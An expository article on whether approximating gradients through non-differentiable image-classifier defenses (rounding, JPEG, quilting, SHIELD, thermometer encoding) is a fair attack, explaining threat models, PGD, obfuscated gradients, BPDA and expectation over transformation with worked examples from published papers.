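# Whether approximating gradients through non-differentiable defenses is a fair attack

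## What a threat model fixes and how gradient attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, in which Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

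The usual way to test a defense is to attack it. The strongest general attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the classifier's error. Some defenses add a step with no usable derivative before the classifier, such as rounding the pixel values, compressing the image as a JPEG, or rebuilding it with a generative model. Attackers respond by substituting an approximate derivative. Defenders have sometimes objected that this violates the conditions under which they promised protection, or that hiding the gradient was the protection. Whether the attack is fair depends on what the defender promised and on how an attacker uses a gradient.

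### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example using the label $c(x)$ that the classifier gives to image $x$ and the true label $c^*(x)$. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the distance $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. The distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest change to any one pixel value) or the $\ell_2$ norm (the straight-line distance over all pixels). With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common $\ell_\infty$ limit is $\epsilon = 0.031$, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

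Such limits are an imperfect convention. Shifting a whole image by one pixel can produce a large $\ell_2$ distance, even though a person wouldn't notice the change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these limits match real threats poorly, but keep them because a precise limit makes a claim testable.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, researchers would measure it against the worst permitted change to each input, but finding that change exactly is usually intractable, so they report accuracy under a particular attack. The result is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. It also depends on how researchers combine results from several attacks. If one attack breaks 40% of the images and another breaks a different 40%, each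 alone leaves 60% robust accuracy, but only 20% of the images survive both. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report that lower figure.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A defender's claim that a defense holds depends on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, what they may access, and what they may change and by how much. The threat model also specifies whether the attacker's goal is untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do, or targeted, meaning they want a particular wrong label, which is harder to get.

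Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal to the attacker or keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm, the training data, and the randomness at test time. The attacker may know the random values that the defense will draw or only their distribution. If the weights stay secret, the threat model should also specify whether the attacker may query the model, and whether the reply contains scores for all classes or just the top label.

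A defender can legitimately keep only some of the items on that list secret. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key is public. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

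The same guide also sets rules for attackers. If a defender claims robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of at most 1.5, an attack that makes some other kind of change may be useful research, but it does not break the defense. According to the guide, a threat model should not "constrain the approach an attacker takes". This remark is about computing budgets, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The principle also applies when a defender tries to restrict the attacker's method by claiming resistance only to gradient-based attacks. Athalye and Carlini, who had broken many defenses, wrote the guide with co-authors including Mądry, whose own defense had survived their attacks, and Goodfellow, who had helped to write a defense they broke.

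Three labels describe how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense. A gray-box attacker knows only part of them, and a paper that uses the term has to specify which part. A black-box attacker has at most query access.

Papers do not all follow this usage. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls an attacker with query access gray-box and reserves black-box for one with no access to the model, who might build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. Other writers call that case "no-box". Definitions of "white-box" also vary. Mucsányi and colleagues define it as access to the architecture and weights, while Athalye and colleagues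 add the defense and the distribution of its randomness, but not the values drawn. Two papers can therefore both report white-box results under different assumptions about whether the attacker may inspect the preprocessing step.

### Projected gradient descent

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ that grows as its output for an input $x$ moves away from the true label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this loss. To find an adversarial example, an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and searches for changes to $x$ that raise the loss. The forward pass computes the model's output from an input. The backward pass then applies the chain rule through the same layers in reverse to compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which describes how the loss changes with each pixel.

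The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, to $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the attack to test against:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

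Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ returns the image to the permitted region around the original $x$ whenever a step takes it outside. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with $\epsilon = 0.031$ and $\alpha = 0.010$, three upward steps take it to 0.530. A fourth takes it to 0.540, and the projection brings it back to 0.531.

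A search of this kind could get stuck on a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They then trained networks on the images that PGD produced, a method called adversarial training, and reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense in 2018, measured 47%, and could not refute the claim. So a model can have gradients that are useful to an attacker and still keep some robustness.

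### Obfuscated gradients

PGD uses only the gradient from the backward pass to choose which way to move the image. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before classification. The derivative of rounding is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. The gradient that reaches the input is then zero, as is its sign, so PGD never moves the image from an ordinary starting point. Measured robust accuracy stays high, even though nobody has shown that the permitted region contains no adversarial example.

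Gradient masking is the general name for defenses that leave attackers without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defense's design makes gradients missing, wrong, random, vanishing or exploding. They contrast these with models that learn misleading gradients during training. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defenses with white-box claims from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They report breaking six of these completely and one partially, each under its own threat model.

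They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect. Rounding is the plain example. Numerical instability can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defense resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans an image in a hundred passes. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. If each contributes a factor of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003; if each contributes 1.1, it is nearly 14,000.

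For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and a differentiable substitute on the backward pass, a technique called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For gradients that vanish or explode, Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterization, in which the attacker searches over another variable that maps to inputs the defense leaves unchanged. An attacker can also avoid gradients altogether and use only the model's outputs.

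For randomness the remedy is averaging. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised expectation over transformation (EOT) for physical objects, which a camera sees from changing angles and in changing light. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a defense that applies a random transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$, before the classifier $f$, the attacker uses

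$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients. The attacker approximates this average using $k$ fresh draws at every step. This requires the distribution $T$, but the attacker doesn't need to know which draw the defense will make later.

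Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed a defense that randomly resized each image and randomly padded its border. Their own strongest attack, which targeted a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred on all ten random draws.

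### Warning signs

A tester often cannot tell from the design whether a defense obfuscates gradients, since designers may do it by accident. Athalye and colleagues therefore list five symptoms:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks without any limit on the change fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
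- A larger permitted change does not bring more success.

In each case, an attacker with more power or information does no better than one with less, or fails even though a successful attack must exist. For instance, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier can beat random guessing. A higher reported accuracy means the attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

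The symptoms suggest a problem, but their absence proves little. Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and they note that randomized models also defeat many attacks that use no gradient. A black-box attack may then fail along with the white-box one, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

Papers still rely on these checks. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector, treats transferred attacks outperforming white-box ones as the primary sign of obfuscation, and finds that white-box attacks do better. But transfer was its only black-box test, and adversarial examples can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the detector's gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) adds a more direct test. It perturbs the input in random directions, measures how the loss changes, and compares that slope with the one from the backward pass. The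 two agreed closely, which is good evidence against missing or wrong gradients at the tested point. This agreement cannot rule out a loss surface where correct local gradients fail to guide the attack toward an adversarial example, which Athalye and colleagues include under shattering.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a model with a hard step on the forward pass and a soft substitute on the backward pass, and acknowledges that the substitute approximates the real step poorly. A poor approximation can favor the defense by making a weak model look strong, so the paper's protocol takes the lowest accuracy over several attacks, including one that uses no gradient.

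### Three questions about fairness

The question of whether an approximate gradient is fair combines three questions, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Did the attacker use only what the threat model grants? This concerns access. Building a stand-in for a preprocessing step may require its code, or its outputs on chosen inputs, or only a rough idea of what it does, and the defender may have granted some of these and withheld others.
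2. Did the attack show that harmful inputs exist within the limit? This concerns the inputs that the attack produced, whatever route led to them. The test is whether the complete defense, with its real forward pass, misclassifies an input inside the permitted distance.
3. Does the result bear on an attacker who knows less? Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, and that the converse does not hold. A white-box break therefore leaves open what someone with only query access could do.

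Suppose a company promises only that its classifier will withstand people who can send it images and read the labels. A researcher obtains the weights, approximates the gradient of the preprocessing step, and finds misclassified images within the stated perturbation limit. The researcher used more access than the company granted, but the misclassified images still exist. It would take a separate experiment to test whether a customer with a thousand queries could have found them.

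## Image transformations and JPEG compression

Adversarial changes often lie in the fine detail of an image, so a simple defense is to disturb that detail in every image before classifying it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared five ways of doing this in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They claimed that an attacker who knew the defense would still struggle, but most of their experiments tested attackers who did not know it. Whether the 2018 attack on their defense was fair depends on whether the defense is judged by that claim or by those experiments.

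### What Guo and colleagues claimed

If $h$ is the classifier and $g$ is the transformation, the defended system returns $h(g(x))$. Guo and colleagues tested these transformations on ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping and rescaling: the defense takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each one to full size, and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction: the defense rounds every color value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels.
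- JPEG compression: the defense compresses the image at quality 75 out of 100 and decompresses it again.
- Total variance minimization: the defense discards a random half of the pixel values and builds the simplest image that roughly agrees with the rest.
- Image quilting: the defense rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million patches of clean photographs.

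Total variance minimization solves a small optimization problem for each image. With a random mask $M$ that is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the others, the defense looks for the image $z$ that minimizes

$$\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The first term penalizes disagreement with the kept values. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it penalizes fine texture. To get the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$, an attacker has to differentiate the solution of this problem, and the problem changes with every new mask. Quilting is even harder to differentiate, because the defense picks each patch from a list of near matches, and that choice can't change gradually.

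Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of these last two defenses to these properties. They expected a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. They wrote that such a function would make the defended system difficult to attack "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the transformation. They also faulted some rival defenses for failing Kerckhoffs' principle. They considered attackers who approximate gradients, and remarked that one step of quilting, which cuts overlapping patches to hide the seams, complicates the use of differentiable approximations.

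Other passages describe a much weaker "gray-box" attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and weights but is "unaware of the defense strategy that is being used". For the main gray-box experiment, Guo and colleagues made adversarial images against an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then applied the transformations to them. The classifier labeled 40–60% of the images correctly with averaging over crops and 30–40% with total variance minimization and quilting, compared with 76% of clean images. They then retrained the network on transformed images and tested it on the same adversarial images, so the attacker no longer had the network's weights. In this black-box setting, quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks.

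Guo and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks directly. An earlier version of their paper calls this experiment white-box and describes an adversary who "knows the input transformations that are used as a defense", while the final version's overview calls it gray-box. The procedure fits the later label better. They ran four standard attacks but describe no way of carrying a gradient through quilting or total variance minimization, so knowing that a defense used either one would have helped the attacker little. Networks defended by cropping, total variance minimization or quilting classified up to 50% of the attacked images correctly.

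The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' comparison with ensemble adversarial training, a method that trains a network on adversarial examples made against several networks. Under DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest boundary between classes, the adversarially trained network kept 1.84% accuracy. The three transformation defenses kept 34.5% to 44.9%, which Guo and colleagues described as 18 to 24 times more robust. But an attacker can differentiate the adversarially trained network from end to end, so DeepFool attacked that whole defense, whereas against quilting it had useful gradients only for the network and not for the quilting step.

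### The identity approximation

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the original image. Let $\ell(z)$ be the classifier's loss on an image $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z\,\ell(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. The attacker can compute the second factor by ordinary backpropagation. For rounding, the first factor is zero almost everywhere, which wipes out the second.

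Athalye and colleagues started from the fact that these defenses return roughly the image they receive. A transformation that changed photographs beyond recognition would ruin the classifier's accuracy on clean images. If $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can act as if $g$ were the identity function, whose matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix $I$. The formula becomes

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z\,\ell(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

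The attacker transforms the image with the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to update the untransformed image. This is the identity approximation, also called the straight-through estimator.

Rounding a pixel value to 3 bits leaves the levels $k/7$ for $k=0,\dots,7$. Suppose a toy classifier takes one pixel as input and changes its label when the rounded value passes 0.5. A pixel at 0.48 rounds to $3/7 \approx 0.429$, while one at 0.51 rounds to $4/7 \approx 0.571$ and gets the other label. A change of 0.03 is therefore enough to flip the class, although the slope of the rounding function at 0.48 is exactly zero.

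PGD with the true gradient leaves the pixel at 0.48. The identity approximation treats the rounding step as having a slope of 1, so the attacker gets the classifier's own gradient, which is positive for this pixel. With a step size of 0.015, the first step moves the pixel to 0.495, which still rounds to 0.429, so the classifier's output doesn't change. The second step moves the pixel to 0.51, and the label flips.

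Approximating the slope of rounding as 1 is accurate for the average over many pixels, although rounding doesn't have that slope at any single pixel value. The average matters because an attacker changes thousands of pixels at once, and the attack depends on how the transformed image responds as a whole. Similar values alone wouldn't justify the approximation, since two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. Suppose the attacker raises every pixel in a region by 0.03, and the original values there are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds. The levels are 0.143 apart, so about 21% of the pixels cross a threshold and jump by 0.143, while the others don't change. The average rounded value rises by $0.21\times0.143=0.03$, the same amount as the average input.

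BPDA in its general form works for a troublesome step anywhere in a network and for steps that don't resemble the identity. Suppose the network first computes $b(x)$, then applies a non-differentiable step $q$, and then applies the remaining layers $a$. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $s$ with $s(u)\approx q(u)$ and uses

$$\nabla_x\,a(q(b(x))) \approx J_b(x)^{\top}\,J_s(b(x))^{\top}\,\nabla a\Big|_{q(b(x))}$$

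The attacker uses only the derivatives of the stand-in $s$ and still evaluates the gradient of the later layers at $q(b(x))$, the real step's output. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was often less effective when the stand-in also replaced the real step on the forward pass. It then failed completely against one of the 2018 defenses and was many times less effective against another. BPDA's steps are not quite in the right direction, so the attacker often needs more of them.

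### Why a wrong slope does not produce a false success

A defender might object that the gradient in this attack does not belong to the defended model. The rounding function has no slope of 1, so the researcher has attacked some other, smoother model. As a description of the search, this is correct. But the search only produces candidates. To count a candidate $x'$ as a success against an image $x$ with true label $y$, the researcher checks two conditions:

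$$\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(g(x'))\neq y$$

Neither condition involves a gradient, and the second uses the unmodified defense. An image that meets both would count even if the attacker found it by luck.

Errors in the approximate gradient can therefore make the search miss an adversarial example, but they cannot make a correctly classified image count as misclassified. In the toy example, an attacker with a limit of 0.03 who starts at 0.40 moves the pixel to 0.43. The defense rounds both values to 0.429, so the label stays the same and the attempt counts as a failure, regardless of the approximate gradient.

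This argument depends on the researcher testing the attack on the real defense. Suppose the toy classifier changed its answer at 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the researcher tested the attack on the smooth stand-in, which leaves the pixel unchanged. Moving the pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 would look like a success, but the real defense rounds both values to 0.429, so both get the same label. A defender could validly object to counting this as a success.

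Two other details can distort an attack's measured success rate. A randomized defense may misclassify an image on one draw and classify it correctly on the next, so a single error is weak evidence of how often the attack works. Image files also store brightness as whole numbers, so saving an image may round off the fractions that the attacker's calculations produce.

The separate question of access remains, since running $h(g(x'))$ requires either a copy of the defense or permission to query it.

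### The 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues matched their method to each transformation. Cropping and rescaling are random but differentiable, so averaging gradients over random draws was enough. They treated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression as the identity function on the backward pass. Total variance minimization and quilting needed both averaging and BPDA.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" first reproduced the defense's apparent success. With a different classifier, InceptionV3, and the smallest perturbation limit in the original paper, the strongest transformations again kept more than 60% accuracy against ordinary attacks. Under the new attack, the strongest defense's accuracy fell to 0%. This targeted attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label on each of 1,000 test images and produced that label every time.

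The attack paper gives two values for the size of these changes. Its summary table lists a root-mean-square limit of 0.005, and its text has 0.05. Guo and colleagues' definitions settle the matter. They measure a change relative to the size of the image, as $\|x'-x\|_2/\|x\|_2$, and the attack used a limit of 0.01 on that scale. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the root-mean-square change is

$$\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sqrt n}=\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\cdot\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n}\le 0.01\times 1$$

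The last factor is the root-mean-square pixel value of the original image. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this factor cannot exceed 1 and the change cannot exceed 0.01, which rules out the text's figure of 0.05. A typical photograph has a root-mean-square value of about 0.5, which gives a change of 0.005, so the table is right and the text is missing a zero. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.005 is little more than one level per pixel. The relative change is a sixth of what Guo and colleagues allowed in their comparison with ensemble adversarial training.

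Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the exact quilting process, a point they attribute to personal communication with Guo and colleagues. This is plausible because the attacker needs to predict roughly which patches the defense will choose, and a different database would give different patches. But the footnote includes no experiment, and Guo and colleagues had already released their source code. To test the idea, someone would have to specify which part stays secret (perhaps the patch database), build the attack with a different database, and measure how many adversarial images still work against the real one.

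The 2018 attack used access that the gray-box experiments withheld. Someone who relies only on the gray-box result, for an attacker "unaware of the defense strategy", can correctly say that Athalye and colleagues tested a different attacker. Their attack does not show that 60% was the wrong figure for the gray-box setting.

But Guo and colleagues also wrote that non-differentiability and randomness would hinder an attacker who knew both functions. The attack tested this claim using knowledge of both functions, and it reduced accuracy to zero with tiny changes to the images. The complaint fails against that claim, and it would fail even if quilting had no meaningful derivative, because the researchers scored the images on the real defense.

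A smaller gap is that Athalye and colleagues broke the transformations only one at a time. Guo and colleagues had also combined them, and reported 51.5% accuracy under DeepFool for cropping, total variance minimization and quilting together. For combinations, Athalye and colleagues rely on earlier work, which found that an ensemble of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. That finding is a good reason to expect the combination to fail, but it is weaker evidence than a successful attack on the combination would be.

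### How an attacker differentiates JPEG

The identity approximation treats JPEG compression as if it did nothing, which is nearly true when compression is light. When compression is heavy, an attacker can improve on this approximation by accounting for what JPEG discards.

A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from color and halves the resolution of the color channels in each direction. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains, and the patterns range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Apart from the loss of color resolution, these steps are reversible and differentiable.

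The encoder then divides each coefficient $C_{ij}$ by an entry $Q_{ij}$ of a quantization table and rounds to the nearest whole number. To decode, the program multiplies the whole number by $Q_{ij}$ again:

$$\hat C_{ij} = Q_{ij}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}\right)$$

People notice errors in coarse patterns more than in fine ones, so JPEG's quantization table has small entries for coarse patterns and large entries for fine ones. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the entry is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern, and all entries double at quality 25. Compression removes any fine pattern whose coefficient is below half its table entry, and adversarial noise often consists of such patterns.

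Only the rounding blocks the gradient. In late 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced it with

$$\mathrm{round}(u)+(u-\mathrm{round}(u))^3$$

The cubic approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is $3(u-\mathrm{round}(u))^2$. For example, if a coefficient is 23 and its table entry is 10, the encoder divides to get 2.3 and rounds to 2, and the decoder returns 20. The true slope of the rounding step is 0, the identity approximation gives 1, and the cubic approximation gives $3\times0.3^2=0.27$. The encoder divides by 10 and the decoder multiplies by 10, so these are also the slopes of the decoded coefficient with respect to the original one.

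| Coefficient (table entry 10) | Decoded value | True slope | Identity | Cubic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 24.9 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |

None of these approximate slopes is the derivative of the real codec. The cubic one is useful because, unlike the other two, it is large when a coefficient is close to a threshold, where a small push will change the decoded image, and close to zero when a small push will have no effect. For example, at quality 50 the finest brightness pattern has a table entry of 99, so a coefficient of 3 would have to grow to about 50 to avoid being rounded to zero. The cubic slope there is about 0.003, so the attacker spends little effort on it. An attacker using the identity approximation can't tell these cases apart and may waste much of the permitted change on patterns that the encoder will erase.

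Shin and Song tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. While searching, their attack used the smooth version of JPEG on both the forward and backward passes, unlike BPDA, which uses a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. They then reduced the finished images to 8-bit pixel values and scored them with TensorFlow's ordinary JPEG encoder and decoder, so the argument about real scoring applies here too. The next table gives the share of images classified as one particular wrong label out of 1,000 classes, when the attack could change each pixel by at most 7 brightness levels.

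| Source of the attacker's gradient | Tested without JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Classifier with smooth JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| Four versions together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The attack in the top row succeeded only 0.1% of the time against JPEG at quality 25 because it did not account for the compression, so testing with that attack alone would make the defense look much stronger than it is. Accounting for the compression raised the success rate to 64.5%, but the new images worked badly at other qualities. Shin and Song therefore combined gradients from qualities 25, 50 and 75 and from a classifier without JPEG. For untargeted attacks, they gave more weight to whichever version the current image fooled least. With the combined gradient, the attacker no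 longer needed to know the quality setting, and the success rate at quality 25 was 69.1%.

The approximation requires little inside knowledge, because the JPEG format is public and an attacker who suspects that a system compresses its inputs can cover the likely settings in advance. This experiment does assume access to the classifier's weights.

### SHIELD and the value of each piece of knowledge

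SHIELD, a defense from 2018, builds on plain JPEG compression. It compresses different parts of an image at randomly chosen qualities, a step called stochastic local quantization. Four networks, trained on images compressed at different qualities, then vote on the label. SHIELD's designers reported that accuracy fell by 17% when the attacker did not know about these measures.

*The Efficacy of Shield under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, 2019) measures how SHIELD's effectiveness changes with what the attacker knows. Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, wrote the first version alone, and SHIELD's designers joined as co-authors on a later one. A dispute over fairness is less likely when the people who made the claim also help design the attack.

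In the first version, Cornelius had to replace three parts of the defense. He replaced the rounding with Shin and Song's smooth JPEG, and the random choice of quality with an average over nine compression levels and the uncompressed image. He also replaced the majority vote with an average of the networks' raw scores, because a vote has no useful derivative: a change in one network's scores has no effect until its vote flips. He then tested the finished images on SHIELD itself. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, SHIELD classified 2 of 1,000 images correctly and gave 994 the label that the attacker had chosen.

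The later version separates the attackers more finely. Without an attack, SHIELD's accuracy was 63.3%.

| What the attacker has | Images given the attacker's chosen label | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture only, with no knowledge of the JPEG step | 0% | 38.1% |
| The architecture and the JPEG defense, but no weights; four substitute networks | 0% | 21.4% |
| Everything, including the weights | 64.3% | 1.7% |

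The white-box targeted success rate is 64.3% here, compared with 99.4% in the first version, although the attacker had full access both times. Success evidently depends on the attack's settings as well as the attacker's access, and 64.3% is not an upper bound on what a white-box attacker can achieve.

Keeping the weights secret stopped the attacker from choosing the label, but it did much less to protect accuracy, which an attacker without the weights still cut by about two-thirds. Cornelius notes that how much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to pass as one particular employee at a face scanner needs a targeted attack, while someone content to pass as any authorized person does not.

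Accounting for the JPEG step also made the attack stronger. An attacker who ignored it reduced accuracy to 38.1%, while one who included it reduced accuracy to 21.4%. Part of that gap comes from the number of substitute networks. A closer comparison is with the attacker who included JPEG but used only one substitute, which reduced accuracy to 30.3%. The substitutes were also trained differently, so even this smaller gap does not isolate the effect of the approximate gradient.

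SHIELD's designers would be partly right to complain about the attacker's access. Their 17% figure was for an attacker who did not know about the compression, and the white-box result does not contradict it. But in the top row of the table, the attacker also did not know about the compression, and accuracy still fell by 40%. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the attack settings differ from those of the original evaluation. Still, a defender could not blame the larger drop on an illegitimate gradient, since that attack did not approximate JPEG at all.

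Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images fooled his own implementation of SHIELD but not the public one. He traced the difference to a setting that cropped each image to its center. The designers had used this cropping in training, as is normal, but accidentally left it on for testing in the public code. Further experiments showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to the robustness they reported. An attacker can differentiate a crop without any approximation, so this part of SHIELD's apparent strength came from using original attacks that left out the crop.

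Cornelius also argued that an attacker could realistically know about the compression. There are few well-known defenses, and fewer than ten JPEG settings produce noticeably different images, so an attacker could try them all. The weights are easier to protect, for example by running the model on a server that customers can only query. Even then, the 0% in the table applies only to particular attacks. In the first version, Cornelius made adversarial images with three of SHIELD's four networks and tested them on the fourth. On average, 29.8% received the attacker's chosen label, compared with 1.4% for attacks that did not combine networks. That attacker already had networks closely related to the target, which an outsider would have to train. Cornelius left that experiment and attacks through repeated queries for later work.

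## Discrete encodings and spiking networks

Rounding and JPEG compression return an image close to the one they receive, so an attacker can treat them as the identity function on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding turns every color value into a string of bits that no longer resembles the input, and spiking networks put a step function inside every neuron. Training either one already required its designers to build substitutes for the missing derivatives. That weakens any objection to an attacker doing the same, though perhaps less than it first seems.

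### How thermometer encoding works

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) builds on a hypothesis by Goodfellow and others that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model, tiny changes to many inputs add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If each value has a weight of size 0.1 and an attacker moves each by 0.031 in the harmful direction, the output shifts by about 9.5.

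The encoding is meant to break this linearity. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ of the code for a color value $x$ is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not those from 0.7 to 1.0, so its code is 1111110000. (The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* prints the complement, 0000001111, which carries the same information.)

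Under a limit of 0.031, an attacker can move a color value of 0.66 only within the range 0.629 to 0.691. No threshold lies in that range, so the change never reaches the network. A value of 0.68 can rise to 0.711, which switches the seventh bit from 0 to 1.

Buckman and colleagues claimed robustness to white-box attackers. According to their abstract, the best accuracy under the "strongest known white-box attack" rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

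### The designers' own attack

Ordinary PGD cannot run on bits, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that can, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It gives each color value a score, or logit, for every level within the permitted distance, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network receives the weighted average of the corresponding codes. This average varies smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to them. During the attack, the weights for each color value gradually concentrate on a single level.

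For a color value of 0.68, LS-PGA blends 1111110000 with 1111111000. With equal weights, the network receives 0.5 in the seventh position, a value that no real image could produce. Buckman and colleagues also used LS-PGA to generate the images for adversarial training, with seven steps per image.

### The stand-in used by BPDA

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass and differentiated this function on the backward pass:

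$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

At $x=0.66$ with ten levels, bits 1 to 6 have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, each with a slope of 1 in $x$. Bits 7 to 10 have value 0 and slope 0.

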